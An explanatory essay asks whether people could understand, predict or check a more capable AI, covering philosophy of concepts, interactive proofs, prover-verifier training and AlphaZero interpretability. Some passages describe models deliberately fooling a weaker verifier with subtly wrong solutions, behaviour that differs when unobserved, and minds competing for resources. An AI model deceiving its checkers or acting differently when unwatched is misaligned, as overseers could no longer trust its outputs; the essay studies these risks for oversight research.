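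Deutsch's argument doesn't rule out a difference in kind between humans and machines, because a difference in kind, as defined here, depends on what a mind can do in practice. The argument does make a permanent difference less likely, because people could try to change themselves. But someone who had to replace part of their brain to follow the alien's theory might not be able to explain it to the rest of us.

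## Whether a mind could have concepts that humans cannot acquire

If nobody could explain any of the alien's theory to the rest of us, we might reasonably doubt that it was a theory. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) developed a similar doubt into a well-known argument that we can't make sense of a mind whose concepts are radically different from our own.

### Davidson's untranslatable language

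A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for sorting and describing the world. The American philosopher Donald Davidson assumes that having a scheme goes with having a language, and that two speakers share a scheme if they can translate each other's languages. A completely alien scheme would therefore belong to a language that we could not translate to any significant extent.

Suppose some creatures exchange long and varied noises that nobody can translate. Davidson thinks any evidence that we can't interpret the noises is also evidence that they aren't speech, but he wants an argument for this. He points out that speakers need beliefs as detailed as what they say. For example, someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright presents herself as believing exactly that. It is hard to see how we could credit a creature with such a specific belief unless we could put it into our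 own words.

Davidson doesn't think an interpreter would help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly. His standard seems too strict. If our translations of Saturnian worked well on everything else, and the Saturnians came back from Pluto with goods they said they had bargained for, we would have good reason to believe them. The case matters here because people might one day rely on a series of machines, each slightly cleverer than the last, to interpret the cleverest one.

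In his main argument, Davidson asks what could make something a conceptual scheme other than our being able to translate it. Philosophers usually say that a scheme organises the world or that it fits experience. Davidson replies that organising a wardrobe means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out separate things, which would make it much like ours. And a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory. An alien scheme would then have to be "largely true but not translatable".

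To show that this makes no sense, Davidson turns to the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth. For every sentence *s* of a language, the theory must imply a statement of the form

*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *p* is a translation of *s* into the language we use to state the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concludes that we don't understand what truth in a language is apart from translation, so we can't call a scheme true and untranslatable at once.

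Davidson also considers languages we can translate only in part. If a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, you will probably decide that she uses the word "yawl" differently, since she can hardly have missed where the mast was. Interpreting anyone means assuming that they are right about most things. When some of what they say still makes no sense, Davidson argues, no principle forces us to attribute the difference to their concepts rather than their beliefs. He concludes that we could never judge that someone's concepts were radically different from ours. For the same reason, he adds, we can't say that everyone shares one conceptual scheme.

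### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. He imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could use the same argument to conclude that adults have no concepts beyond theirs, and they would be wrong. There might also be beings who have concepts we can't acquire, just as we have concepts these people can't. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books compares humans to a dog that can't understand calculus, and suggests that we may lack the concepts for a more advanced physics.

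Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that Nagel only explains why his own view is intuitive and never discusses Davidson's reason for departing from intuition, which was Tarski's test. But the example of the nine-year-olds shows what is wrong with that reason too. Tarski's test requires a translation into the language of whoever states the theory of truth, and adults can state such a theory for adult language. The nine-year-olds can't state one, but their inability doesn't make the adults' sentences any less true.

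Nagel's reply doesn't address a completely untranslatable language, because nine-year-olds understand most of what adults say about meals, trains and the weather. From this they can tell that adults are speaking. When adults correctly predict an eclipse, the children also have reason to think that the part they can't follow means something. So Davidson seems right that we could recognise alien concepts only if we already shared a good deal with the mind that had them, but it doesn't follow that no such concepts exist. A machine that has learned from human writing would be more like the adults than like speakers of a completely untranslatable language.

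Edward thinks Nagel is wrong to say that Davidson limits what exists to what humans can conceive. Edward imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a player resign. The other player could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow this however patiently the adults explain it, even though the child knows every word they use. Similarly, a superior being's statements might all translate into English and still be beyond every human reader. Davidson rules out truths that our language can't express, which leaves room for truths that it can express but we can't understand.

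In Edward's example, the child could check the claim. The winning side moves four times and the loser replies three times, so with up to 30 possible replies each time, there are at most 30³ = 27,000 lines of play. A child who checked one a minute would finish within 450 hours. The child would then know that the checkmate was unavoidable, but might still have no overall idea why. The child can't hold the lines of play in mind together, so more vocabulary wouldn't help.

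The psychologist Susan Carey argues in *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011) that children's thinking changes qualitatively as they acquire new concepts. Children build new systems of concepts from old ones. The new systems are more powerful, and sometimes they are incommensurable with the old ones, meaning that neither translates into the other. For instance, a child who thinks of numbers only as the words for counting can't express "three quarters" in those terms, but can learn what it means. If Carey is right, we may still be able to learn a concept that we can't translate into our current language. Nagel's example needs people who, unlike ordinary children, never develop past the age of nine, and he can't show that human adults are stuck at some later stage.

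### Cognitive closure

Other philosophers think that people are permanently limited. Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they aren't. In his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, Jerry Fodor argued that any mind has bounds on what it can think, and called this epistemic boundedness. He also held that people are born with every concept they will ever be able to express. On that view, people could never acquire a concept they weren't born with. Fodor's view also implies that Aristotle was born with the concept of an aeroplane, which is hard to believe, and it contradicts Carey's account of development.

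In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. He points out that monkeys can think of things that rats can't, and that humans can think of things that monkeys can't, such as electrons. Electrons are no less real because monkeys can't think about them. Human minds also evolved with a structure of their own, and McGinn sees no guarantee that this structure suits every problem people come across.

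His own example is consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but thinks people can't form the concept of that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and he thinks studying the brain from outside won't show this either. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's later book in the London Review of Books, Fodor summarises McGinn's view as saying that people are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way". If people aren't smart enough, a machine with more of the same abilities might solve the problem, but if they are smart in the wrong way, the machine would need a different design.

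McGinn admits that a long history of failure is no proof. His closest historical precedent counts against him. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought people could never have a true science of matter, for much the same reason McGinn gives about consciousness. McGinn concedes that Locke now appears to have been wrong.

### Can a monkey be baffled?

Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a scathing review of McGinn's book, is not persuaded by the monkey example. Monkeys can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so the monkey "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the questions about consciousness, so Dennett asks for a real creature that can definitely understand some question but could never understand the answer.

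McGinn had anticipated something like this. David Hume thought that all our ideas are copies of things we have perceived. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but imagines a mind that does work this way. It could never think of atoms, because nobody perceives them, and so could never explain what our physics explains. It might still notice that the physical world needed explaining, and remain puzzled forever. The description is coherent, but an invented mind isn't the example Dennett wanted. Edward's chess child is also invented, but comes closer because people do differ in how far ahead they can see in chess.

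Dennett's objection weakens McGinn's claim about consciousness more than it weakens the general idea of closure. If monkeys can't tell that they lack the concept of an electron, people might likewise lack the concepts for whole subjects without ever feeling baffled. Dennett accepts that people may never understand some things, but he objects that McGinn declared consciousness one of them without looking closely at what cognitive science had found.

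Dennett also accuses Chomsky and Fodor of inconsistency. Both praise the human ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. He asks why those wouldn't include the sentences that answer their mysteries. They could reply, as the example of the chess child suggests, that someone can understand every sentence of an explanation and still not follow the whole.

### Using a theory without grasping it

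In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry think McGinn treats two kinds of failure as one. They call people representationally closed to something if people can never produce a true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if people can never grasp it intuitively. Either failure can occur without the other, which gives four possible situations.

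| | People can grasp the theory intuitively | People can't grasp the theory intuitively |
|---|---|---|
| **People can reach a true theory** | the Earth moves | quantum superposition, perhaps |
| **People can't reach a true theory** | they are satisfied with a false one, as McGinn thinks materialists about consciousness are | consciousness, according to McGinn |

McGinn describes heads spinning and a feeling of eeriness. Vlerick and Boudry reply that such feelings show at most psychological closure, whereas McGinn concludes that people can't reach the true theory at all. Science has often established claims that seemed absurd at first, such as that the Earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill people and that solid objects are mostly empty space.

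Quantum mechanics is their test case. They say that, according to the theory, a particle can be in two places at once. The physicist Richard Feynman, who understood the theory about as well as anyone, used to say that nobody understands it. Yet physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe accurately how particles behave. If the theory is broadly correct, people have a true account of something they may never be able to picture. Dennett adds that even Feynman didn't say that nobody would ever understand it.

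The example counts against McGinn, because it shows that bafflement doesn't prevent people from finding a theory. It is weaker evidence about concepts that only a superior mind could form, because people invented quantum mechanics. Physicists can derive new results from it, spot a student's mistake and say where the theory applies, and they may lack only a mental picture of what it describes. They might understand a machine's theory much less well, and get correct predictions from its equations without knowing why the equations had that form or how to adapt them to a new problem. This wouldn't meet Vlerick and Boudry's standard for the first kind of understanding, which requires a connected web of ideas about the subject as well as an accurate description.

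Vlerick and Boudry say they haven't shown that the human mind could understand everything. Boudry (2023) goes further. He distinguishes bare brains from brains with outside support, and argues that people can combine these supports in endless ways. He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who declares something a permanent mystery, who should show that no possible combination would bring people any closer to solving it. Dennett made a similar point when he wrote that an unaided brain probably couldn't grasp long division.

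Nobody could meet Boudry's demand, because nobody can survey every aid that people might invent. That is a good reason not to call a particular problem unsolvable, but it doesn't show that every problem is solvable, since the demand would be impossible to meet either way.

### What it is like to be a bat

Concepts are easy to confuse with experiences. In his 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Nagel argued that a creature is conscious only if there is something it is like to be it. Being a bat is presumably like something, though being a pebble isn't. *Bringing Mind to Matter*, in The New Atlantis, explains his argument that no amount of objective knowledge about a creature's body captures its experience. Someone could learn everything about how bats navigate by echoes and still not know how it feels to do so.

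McGinn concludes from cases like this that you can't form the concept of an experience unless you have experiences of that kind. A man born blind can't grasp what seeing red is like, and people can't grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. Dennett complains that McGinn assumes these facts without arguing for them. Nagel himself wasn't entirely pessimistic, and suggested that people might one day develop an objective way to describe experiences.

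Even if we can't know what a bat's experience is like, we can understand how it hunts, because we know how echolocation works. Likewise, a mathematician blind from birth can follow every step of a sighted colleague's proof. So a machine could have experiences that no human could imagine, or none at all, and still reason in ways that people could follow. Conversely, your sister's experiences may be very like yours, but this won't help you follow her work in algebraic geometry.

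Humans might lack the concepts to follow a machine's reasoning about its own experiences. McGinn thinks the limits on our concepts of experience also affect our chances of explaining consciousness. If a full explanation of a bat's consciousness had to use the concept of what echolocation feels like, humans could never complete it. This limit would apply to the theory of consciousness, but it wouldn't make the machine's reasoning about physics or engineering harder to follow.

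### A million concepts

These philosophers say little about what a concept does for the mind that has it. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram offers an account that makes it easier to ask what a larger mind would gain. He argues that for many processes, the only general way to find out what will happen is to go through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility, and no brain, however large, can get around it. But every such process also contains regularities that let a mind skip ahead. For example, you can catch a ball without tracking each of its atoms.

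A concept compresses one of these regularities into a form that a mind can store and pass on. The word "rock", for instance, stands for an endless variety of images. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram wonders whether that number reflects the size of our brains. A much larger brain might be able to use millions. We invented words for what we cared about, which may be why we think we have words for everything. Nobody has named all the detailed patterns that clouds make, for example.

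Artificial neural networks may already have concepts that humans have no words for. When a network processes many inputs, its internal states form clusters, which Wolfram calls "emergent concepts". He says there can easily be millions of them, mostly with no matching word in any human language. But he isn't sure that they all count as concepts. Some may be useful only at one point in one network, and researchers have only begun to measure how much the rest overlap with human concepts. Similarly, most of the pictures that an image generator could produce fall between the things we have words for. Some seem to contain something we should recognise but can't identify.

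Wolfram expects a mind with more concepts to use single words where people need long phrases. It would communicate faster, but its language would take longer to learn and be less flexible, like today's technical jargon. More working memory would also allow more deeply nested sentences. A larger brain could probably control more things at once. He notes that people can fly helicopters but couldn't manage quadcopters until electronic controllers handled most of the control.

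People could easily give short names to a million new concepts from a machine, since 30,000 words make 900 million two-word combinations, but learning the concepts would take too long. At a rough rate of ten a day, 30,000 concepts take about eight years to learn, and a million take more than 270. A person might therefore be able to learn any one of the machine's concepts, but never more than a small fraction of them. This isn't cognitive closure in McGinn's sense, since no single concept is out of reach. It would still be a serious obstacle to understanding the machine if its ordinary thoughts each drew on thousands of unfamiliar concepts at once.

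Abstraction might reduce the load, since someone who has the concept of a big cat can learn many facts about lions and tigers together. But abstract concepts also build on one another. Wolfram says that often the only way to explain one is to explain all the concepts beneath it, and he thinks a bigger brain could probably reach higher levels of abstraction.

Even so, he doesn't think discussing such minds is as hopeless as teaching algebra to a cat. People have a general theory of computation, which sets limits on large brains as well as small ones. A larger brain would also have to work by finding regularities, and people can use mathematics to describe regularities they can't picture. An animal that relied on smell, for instance, might sort odours along several hundred dimensions, where human colour vision has three. Nobody can imagine that many dimensions, but the same kind of mathematics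 describes both cases.

Wolfram's other reason comes from his own experience. When he comes to understand a very abstract idea, he usually finds that it needs the same patterns of thought as simpler ones, and he often understands it by analogy with something familiar. Exceptions include his discovery that very simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, which he says led him to a new way of thinking. This reason is weaker than the others because he can report only on abstractions he managed to understand.

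His argument also supports a limited conclusion, because describing a mind is easier than sharing its thoughts. People could learn hardly any of a machine's million concepts and still know that it had them, how it had acquired them and what sort of thing they helped it to predict, whereas a cat knows nothing of the kind about us.

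## Predicting and checking a more capable mind

People who can't share a machine's concepts might still be able to predict what it will achieve and check what it produces, because neither requires thinking the way the machine does.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky's argument about prediction starts from chess. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move you predicted in each position. So if Deep Blue plays better than you, you can't predict all its moves.

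This rules out only perfect prediction by unaided thought. Someone with a second copy of the program could run it to see what the first would do. A weaker player can predict many moves because some are forced or obvious. But a person who predicts each move with 90% accuracy has only about a 1.5% chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right, and the moves they miss may well be the ones that decide the game.

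The result, on the other hand, gets easier to predict as the gap in skill grows. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the points. That is 76% for a gap of 200, 91% for 400 and 99% for 800.

Arbital adds an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both players, but you would much rather play against RandomBlue. Suppose you gave a 2% chance to a move that lets you take the queen for nothing. If RandomBlue makes it, you take the queen and expect to win, but if Deep Blue makes it, you look for the trap. Your probabilities leave out your knowledge that Deep Blue compared the moves and rated this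 one best. This can only happen to a reasoner with limited computing power, since an unlimited one would already have worked out where every move led.

All of this depends on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. If someone had secretly set it to lose as quickly as possible, you would predict the wrong result with the same confidence.

Arbital argues that people could still learn something about a mind whose goals they didn't know. If explorers found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for. Many different goals require energy, so the means can be easier to recognise than the end. People could also look at the results of the mind's past actions and expect similar results in future. But different goals can produce the same record for a long time. An employee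 who never steals while the cameras are on may be honest or merely careful, and you can't tell from the record what they will do when the cameras are off.

Chess is also an unusually tidy domain, because a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and nothing off the board counts. If you asked a very capable machine to end malaria, you might confidently predict that malaria would end, but you couldn't say what else would happen, because the goal covers only malaria. In a domain as simple as noughts and crosses, the difficulty disappears because people already know how to play perfectly, so no mind can outplay a careful person.

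### Watching a much faster mind

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks what ordinary humans could learn about a society of minds that run as software on faster and faster computers. At first, the humans could record what happened and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. If the minds ran a million times faster than ours, a recording of one day of our time would take more than 2,700 years to watch at a human pace.

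Hutter thinks the recording equipment would eventually fail to keep up too. People could then measure only coarse statistics, just as you can measure a city's electricity use without knowing what its residents are talking about. He compares the result to a black hole seen from a safe distance, an interesting physical object that nobody would recognise as a society.

He supports this by arguing that the minds would have good reasons to compress their data, for example to save memory, and that fully compressed data looks like random noise. That is true for someone who has only the data. But the minds would need a method for unpacking it, and anyone else who had that method could unpack it too. The machines the minds built in the outside world also wouldn't look like noise. So the argument shows that people couldn't eavesdrop without help, but not that the minds would be unable to explain themselves.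 Hutter accepts that the minds might slow down and give people information at a rate they could absorb, but he expects this to last only briefly, because a human brain can take in only so much.

Hutter does predict that if many such minds compete, most of them will eventually be ones that seek computing resources. Those that seek more will tend to get more and spread, whatever goals their designers gave them. Like Arbital's inference from the alien cables, this is a prediction about means that doesn't require knowing the ends. But it depends on there being many competitors, and Hutter says that a single mind or a tightly regulated society could be quite different.

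Hutter also considers the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit, as skill at noughts and crosses does. Minds that had reached the limit would differ only in speed and in the information they had. If humans were close to the limit, they could understand a recording of such minds by playing it slowly enough. Hutter doubts that humans are that close but says he can't rule it out.

### Finding an answer and checking one

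Predicting a mind is only one way to deal with it. People can also ask it questions and check the answers, which is often easier than finding them. Take these eight numbers:

13, 22, 37, 41, 58, 64, 79, 95.

If you have eight numbers and want to know whether any of them add up to 200, there are 256 possible combinations, and you might try dozens before finding one that works. But if somebody suggests 41, 64 and 95, you can check with two additions.

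The gap widens quickly as the list gets longer. A list of fifty numbers has about a million billion possible selections, but checking a proposed answer takes at most 49 additions. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, but no known method is fast for every long list of large numbers.

The person checking doesn't need to trust whoever found the answer or know how they found it. The checker can add up the numbers and see if the total is 200, whether they came from a lucky guess, a week of work or a superintelligence.

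Minea (2019) notes in *Interactive Proofs* that a "yes" is easy to check in problems of this type, but a "no" often isn't. If somebody tells you that no selection adds up to 200, they may have no short proof to show you, and you may have to repeat most of the search.

It also isn't certain that finding answers is harder than checking them. Every problem whose answers are quick to check might also have a quick method for finding them that nobody has discovered. Computer scientists call this question P versus NP. Most of them believe that some of these problems have no such method, but nobody has proved it. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-written proof of a related claim about calculating with polynomials. The proofs don't settle P versus NP. According to РБК-Україна's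 *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, the Oxford computer scientist Varun Kanade thinks they may bring researchers closer to an answer, but that reaching it will probably take new approaches.

### Convincing someone that two graphs differ

A checker can sometimes verify a "no" answer by asking questions. The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with links between some pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other.

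A prover can show that two graphs are the same by giving a relabelling that turns one into the other, which a checker can verify link by link. Showing that two graphs differ is harder, because every relabelling has to fail, and a graph with 20 points has about 2.4 billion billion of them. According to the University of Washington lecture notes *IP = PSPACE*, nobody knows whether there is always a short written proof that two graphs differ.

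There is, however, a simple conversation that does the job:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. The checker shuffles that graph's labels at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it was.
4. The checker accepts the answer if it matches the coin toss, and starts again with a new toss.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six links, and every point has two links, so simple counting doesn't tell them apart. The checker tosses the coin, gets the triangles, shuffles the labels and sends this list of links: 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5, 5–2. The prover finds no route from point 1 to point 2. The hexagon has a route between any two points, so the list must describe the triangles.

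If the two graphs really differ, a capable enough prover gets every round right. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. It makes no difference how clever the cheater is, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin toss.

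With six points, the checker could see the difference without help. The conversation is useful for much larger graphs, where the prover may rely on a feature that the checker would never find. The checker ends up convinced but "learns nothing about the reasons" (Mennicke, 2026, *Interactive Proof Systems*). The prover only repeated coin-toss results that the checker already knew. The checker could have written out the whole conversation alone, so a record of it wouldn't convince anybody else.

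This holds only if the checker follows the rules. The lecture notes *Non-Interactivity and Graph Non-Isomorphism* point out that a dishonest checker can learn more than it should. For example, it could send a third graph and find out which of the original two it matches. The prover could also cheat if it could see the coin or predict the toss. A person using this method on a much more capable machine would therefore need a source of randomness that the machine couldn't observe or influence.

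People could therefore check a machine's result with great confidence even if they could never learn the concepts it used. Something similar can happen with an ordinary written proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow was correct but had so far learned very little from it.

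### How much a weak checker can verify

The graph example is one case of a much more general result, known as IP = PSPACE, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1992. It concerns a checker that has limited time but can toss coins and question a prover it doesn't trust. Such a checker can verify exactly those claims that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. "Limited" and "moderate" mean that the time and memory grow no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length.

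Many claims about games are of this kind. Suppose somebody claims that White can force a win within 50 moves. If Black has 30 possible replies to each move, a written proof might have to cover more than 10⁷² lines of play. A computer could explore the lines one at a time and reuse the same memory, but it would take far too long. Under the theorem, the checker could become almost certain of the claim after a conversation of manageable length.

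The method turns logic into algebra, because a lie about a polynomial is easy to catch. Take the formula "*x* or *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0 for false or 1 for true. Three of the four combinations make it true. The expression

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*

equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up *g* over all four combinations counts the solutions. Suppose a cheating prover claims that there are four.

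1. The checker asks for an expression *h*(*x*) that adds up *g* over both values of *y*. The honest answer is *x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The cheater needs 4 and sends 2*x* + 1 instead.
2. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in place of *x*. The cheater's expression gives 15.
3. The checker works out *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) = 7 + 1 = 8. This isn't 15, so the prover lied.

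Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the lie would have gone undetected for only one of the 101 numbers the checker might have picked.

With two variables, counting the solutions directly would have been quicker. But a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations, and the checker can still check the count in about 100 rounds, removing one variable in each. The expressions are more complicated than straight lines, so the checker picks from a much larger range of numbers to keep the risk small. Mennicke's lecture then shows how to extend the method from counting solutions to every claim the theorem covers.

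The theorem is encouraging for anyone who has to deal with a cleverer mind, because no amount of intelligence helps a prover cheat. But its use is seriously limited, since an honest prover may need enormous computing power. To answer the checker's questions about 100 variables, it might have to add up 10³⁰ terms, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion terms a second. The standard definition allows the prover unlimited power. Mennicke shows that a moderate amount of memory is always enough, but this puts no practical limit on the time needed. A real machine could therefore be far cleverer than any person and still be unable to act as the prover.

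The claim must also be completely formal. "This formula has exactly 12 solutions" qualifies, but "this medicine is safe" doesn't, because nobody can turn everything that might go wrong in a patient's body into a polynomial. People could check a formal model of the medicine and still be wrong about how well the model fits the body.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried a looser version of the same idea on school arithmetic problems written in ordinary language. They used two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, a large prover and a verifier trained with about a thousandth as much computation. The prover wrote out solutions, and the verifier estimated whether each was correct.

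In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. The prover earned a reward when the verifier accepted a correct solution from its helpful role or a wrong one from its sneaky role. The researchers added these wrong solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick rarely worked again.

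OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes example solutions to a problem in which Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. A sneaky solution from the first round calculates 5 × 9 as 36. A sneaky solution from the third round does the arithmetic correctly but misreads the problem, multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three, and arrives at 75.

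For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways, and were largely unintelligible by late in training.

To test whether people could judge the solutions, the researchers gave 75 paid reviewers 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements. The reviewers made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as on those from the untrained prover. They did as well with the helpful prover as with the untrained one, although the helpful prover could solve more problems. So training a model to satisfy a small verifier also kept its solutions readable for people, even though the training did not directly reward this.

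The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

The size of the verifier also mattered. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't get harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures, but they also suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. If that suspicion is right, people could use this method on a machine somewhat more capable than themselves but not on one vastly more capable.

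The experiment is far from a test of superhuman minds. The reviewers could have solved the problems themselves with more time, and the training required a known answer to every problem. The evidence that people also find sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to spot comes from a flawed pilot study with ten reviewers. They saw the rounds in order, so they may have become tired or more practised by the later ones.

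In a smaller experiment, reported in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) found a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. They trained one model only to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and it lost reward if it made a wrong answer look convincing. The results on 1,024 test problems were as follows.

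| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both, as in Kirchner and colleagues' method | 22.3% |

The comparison may exaggerate the advantage. Kim and Lee suggest that the single model did badly partly because it couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the translator, and using a smaller verifier made little difference to how readable the solutions were. They also didn't test the solutions on people, though the ones they looked at had become shorter and better organised.

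Separating the solver from the translator also means that a reader could check the solution and still be wrong about how the solver reached its answer. The translator is rewarded for keeping that answer and satisfying the verifier, not for describing the solver's process.

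## What people have learned from machines that outperform them

Chess and Go are good tests of whether people can also learn how a more capable machine thinks, because programs have beaten the best human players for years. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so nothing forced it to use human concepts. That makes it a better test than Deep Blue, whose programmers relied largely on human chess knowledge.

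### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who will probably win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. For each concept, they wrote a rule that turns a position into a number, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They recorded the network's internal activity as a list of numbers **z** and searched for weights **w** that made the weighted sum **w** · **z** match the concept's number. If the same weights also work on new positions, the network represents the concept in a form that is easy to extract.

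Many concepts passed this test, including whether a player is in check and whether the opponent threatens checkmate. The researchers could read them much less accurately from the board alone or from an untrained network, so AlphaZero had learned to compute them. It had also learned to value the pieces much as human players do.

The match was far from complete. The network has 20 main layers, and most of the human concepts stopped getting clearer after about the tenth. McGrath and colleagues couldn't explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. Their method also finds only correlations, so AlphaZero might compute a concept without using it to choose moves.

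AlphaZero's first moves in chess became less varied as it trained, whereas those of human players became more varied over time. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about equal weight, and by the end of training its preferences were about as varied as an even choice among seven moves. Before 1800, human players nearly always moved the king's pawn two squares, and they later came to use several other first moves.

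One of McGrath's co-authors, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He wrote that the second version was better than the first at judging what pieces were worth, and that later versions were better at judging attacks on the king. He hadn't yet seen the analysis of the network, which suggested a similar order. An expert could therefore explain in ordinary chess terms why one version beat another, though all the versions Kramnik compared came from the first 13% of training.

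### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps whoever learns it to solve a task, and represented it as a direction **v** in the network's activity. Their method had four steps:

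1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had considered. They looked for the simplest **v** that gave the chosen line at least as high a score at every move *t*, so that **v** · **z**ₜ(chosen) ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ(worse). For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.
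3. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions of that type. This student trained on some examples, and they tested it on others.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, so 17 or 18 in every thousand remained. The removals don't show that people couldn't have learned the other concepts, since many were probably familiar ideas or applied to just one position. But the third step would also have removed any concept that was too hard for the student, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

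Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the players as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

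| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report no control group, such as grandmasters who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the players may have learned only that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the latter possibility but point out that top players already look for such moves. They included a control when they taught the student network, which learned less from random AlphaZero positions than from examples of a concept. A similar control would have made the grandmaster results more convincing.

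In a position illustrating one of the concepts the players were trying to learn, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's defences enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better off. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

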